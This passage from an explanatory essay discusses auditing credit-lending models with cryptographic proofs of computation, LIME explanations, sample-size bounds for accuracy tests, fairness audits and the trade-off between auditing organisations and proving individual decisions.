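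The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly. But LIME's scorecard only approximates the model, so the applicant might get a correctly computed but poor description of it. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender can train a model to make biased decisions while producing explanations that look innocent. The lender could then commit to that model and give a valid proof for every explanation. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model, but leave that to other research.

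### Whether the model is any good

A model certified as accurate on audit data may still be inaccurate on new data. Luck and colleagues showed that a model certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on audit data could score below 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source.

The test data must therefore be independent of both the model and the data the lender trained it on. Luck and colleagues propose that the lender commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases at random. The auditor then sends the cases to the lender, which proves how the committed model performs on them.

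They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the lender claims an error rate of at most *t*. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on *n* test cases is at most *t* + *δ*, and may then conclude that the true rate is at most *t* + 2*δ*. The chance of failing a model that meets the claim, or passing one that is worse than *t* + 2*δ*, is at most

2*e*^(−2*nδ*²).

With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. If the lender claims an error rate of 10 per cent, the auditor passes it when the measured rate is at most 12 per cent, and can be confident that the true rate is no more than 14 per cent. Reducing *δ* to 1 point lowers the limit on the true rate to 12 per cent but requires 40,000 cases.

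The auditor can't safely reuse the cases once the lender has seen them, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. These are hard to get in lending because it can take years to find out whether somebody repays, and nobody ever finds out whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The auditor may therefore learn little about applicants like ours from a test on past borrowers.

A lender using an accurate model can also refuse someone who would have repaid. If the model's estimate that the applicant has a 9.1 per cent chance of defaulting is correct, about 91 out of 100 people like her would repay, and the lender's policy is to refuse all of them. Whether that policy is reasonable depends on the lender's costs and on what society expects of lenders, so no proof about the model can answer that question.

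### How audits and per-decision evidence depend on each other

A proof that the committed model decided the applicant's case is useful only if somebody competent approved that model. Somebody also has to guard the signing keys, publish the reference list of approved software and keep old versions. An organisation has to do these jobs, and an auditor can check whether it does them properly.

An auditor can check a lender's model approvals much more easily than judge a million decisions from a sample of 60. If the lender approves 12 models a year, the auditor can examine all 12 approvals in detail, and the proofs connect each decision to one of those approvals.

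Per-decision evidence gives auditors something better to test than change tickets. Software can check the proof for every decision, and auditors can investigate any decision whose proof fails or is missing.

Verified computation can also improve audits of group fairness. A lender that chooses its own test data can pick cases that make it look fair, or use a fairer model during the audit than it uses for real decisions. In Franzese and colleagues' system, each applicant gives the auditor a commitment to the data she sent. The lender later proves the gap in approval rates on those real applications, and the auditor checks a random selection of the decisions behind it. The number of checks needed levels off as the number of decisions grows. Each applicant's request took about 0.23 seconds, and the later audit averaged 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million weights.

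The method assumes that each record states which group the person belongs to, which a lender may not know. But it lets the applicant contribute to an answer that she couldn't get from her own case.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue for combining audits of an organisation's processes with tests of its technology. They think the quality of the process and the quality of the results are each incomplete evidence about a system. They also cite earlier work that found little dialogue between researchers in the two areas.

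### Which deserves priority?

There is a serious case for putting audits of organisations first. A lender that judges people by their clothes could prove that its system produced every refusal as designed. If most harm comes from bad systems that run as designed, such proofs do little good, and the money would be better spent on asking why the lender built the system, who tested it and whether anyone listens to complaints. Kim and colleagues report the criticism that auditors have concentrated on models' outputs and so failed to understand the organisations around them. Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging one component in isolation.

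This seems right about a system that nobody has examined properly. But none of these papers measures how much harm comes from bad design and how much from faulty execution, and faulty execution can also do a lot of harm. The Equifax case involved test code on a live server. If that code wasn't part of the approved software, checking a hardware attestation against a list of approved versions could have exposed the problem before hundreds of thousands of people got wrong scores.

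Audits of organisations also rely heavily on what the organisation shows the auditor. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by the developers of the most capable models. Deception would be harder if the company couldn't change the evidence afterwards.

The choice is less stark in practice because the costs and deadlines differ. A signed log is cheap, but the lender has to start it before making any decision that people later dispute. The lender can examine the model's design at any time, and can often wait for a complaint before producing a proof. So a lender with a limited budget should probably start the log immediately, spend most of the remaining money finding out whether its model is any good, and prove individual outputs when people challenge them.
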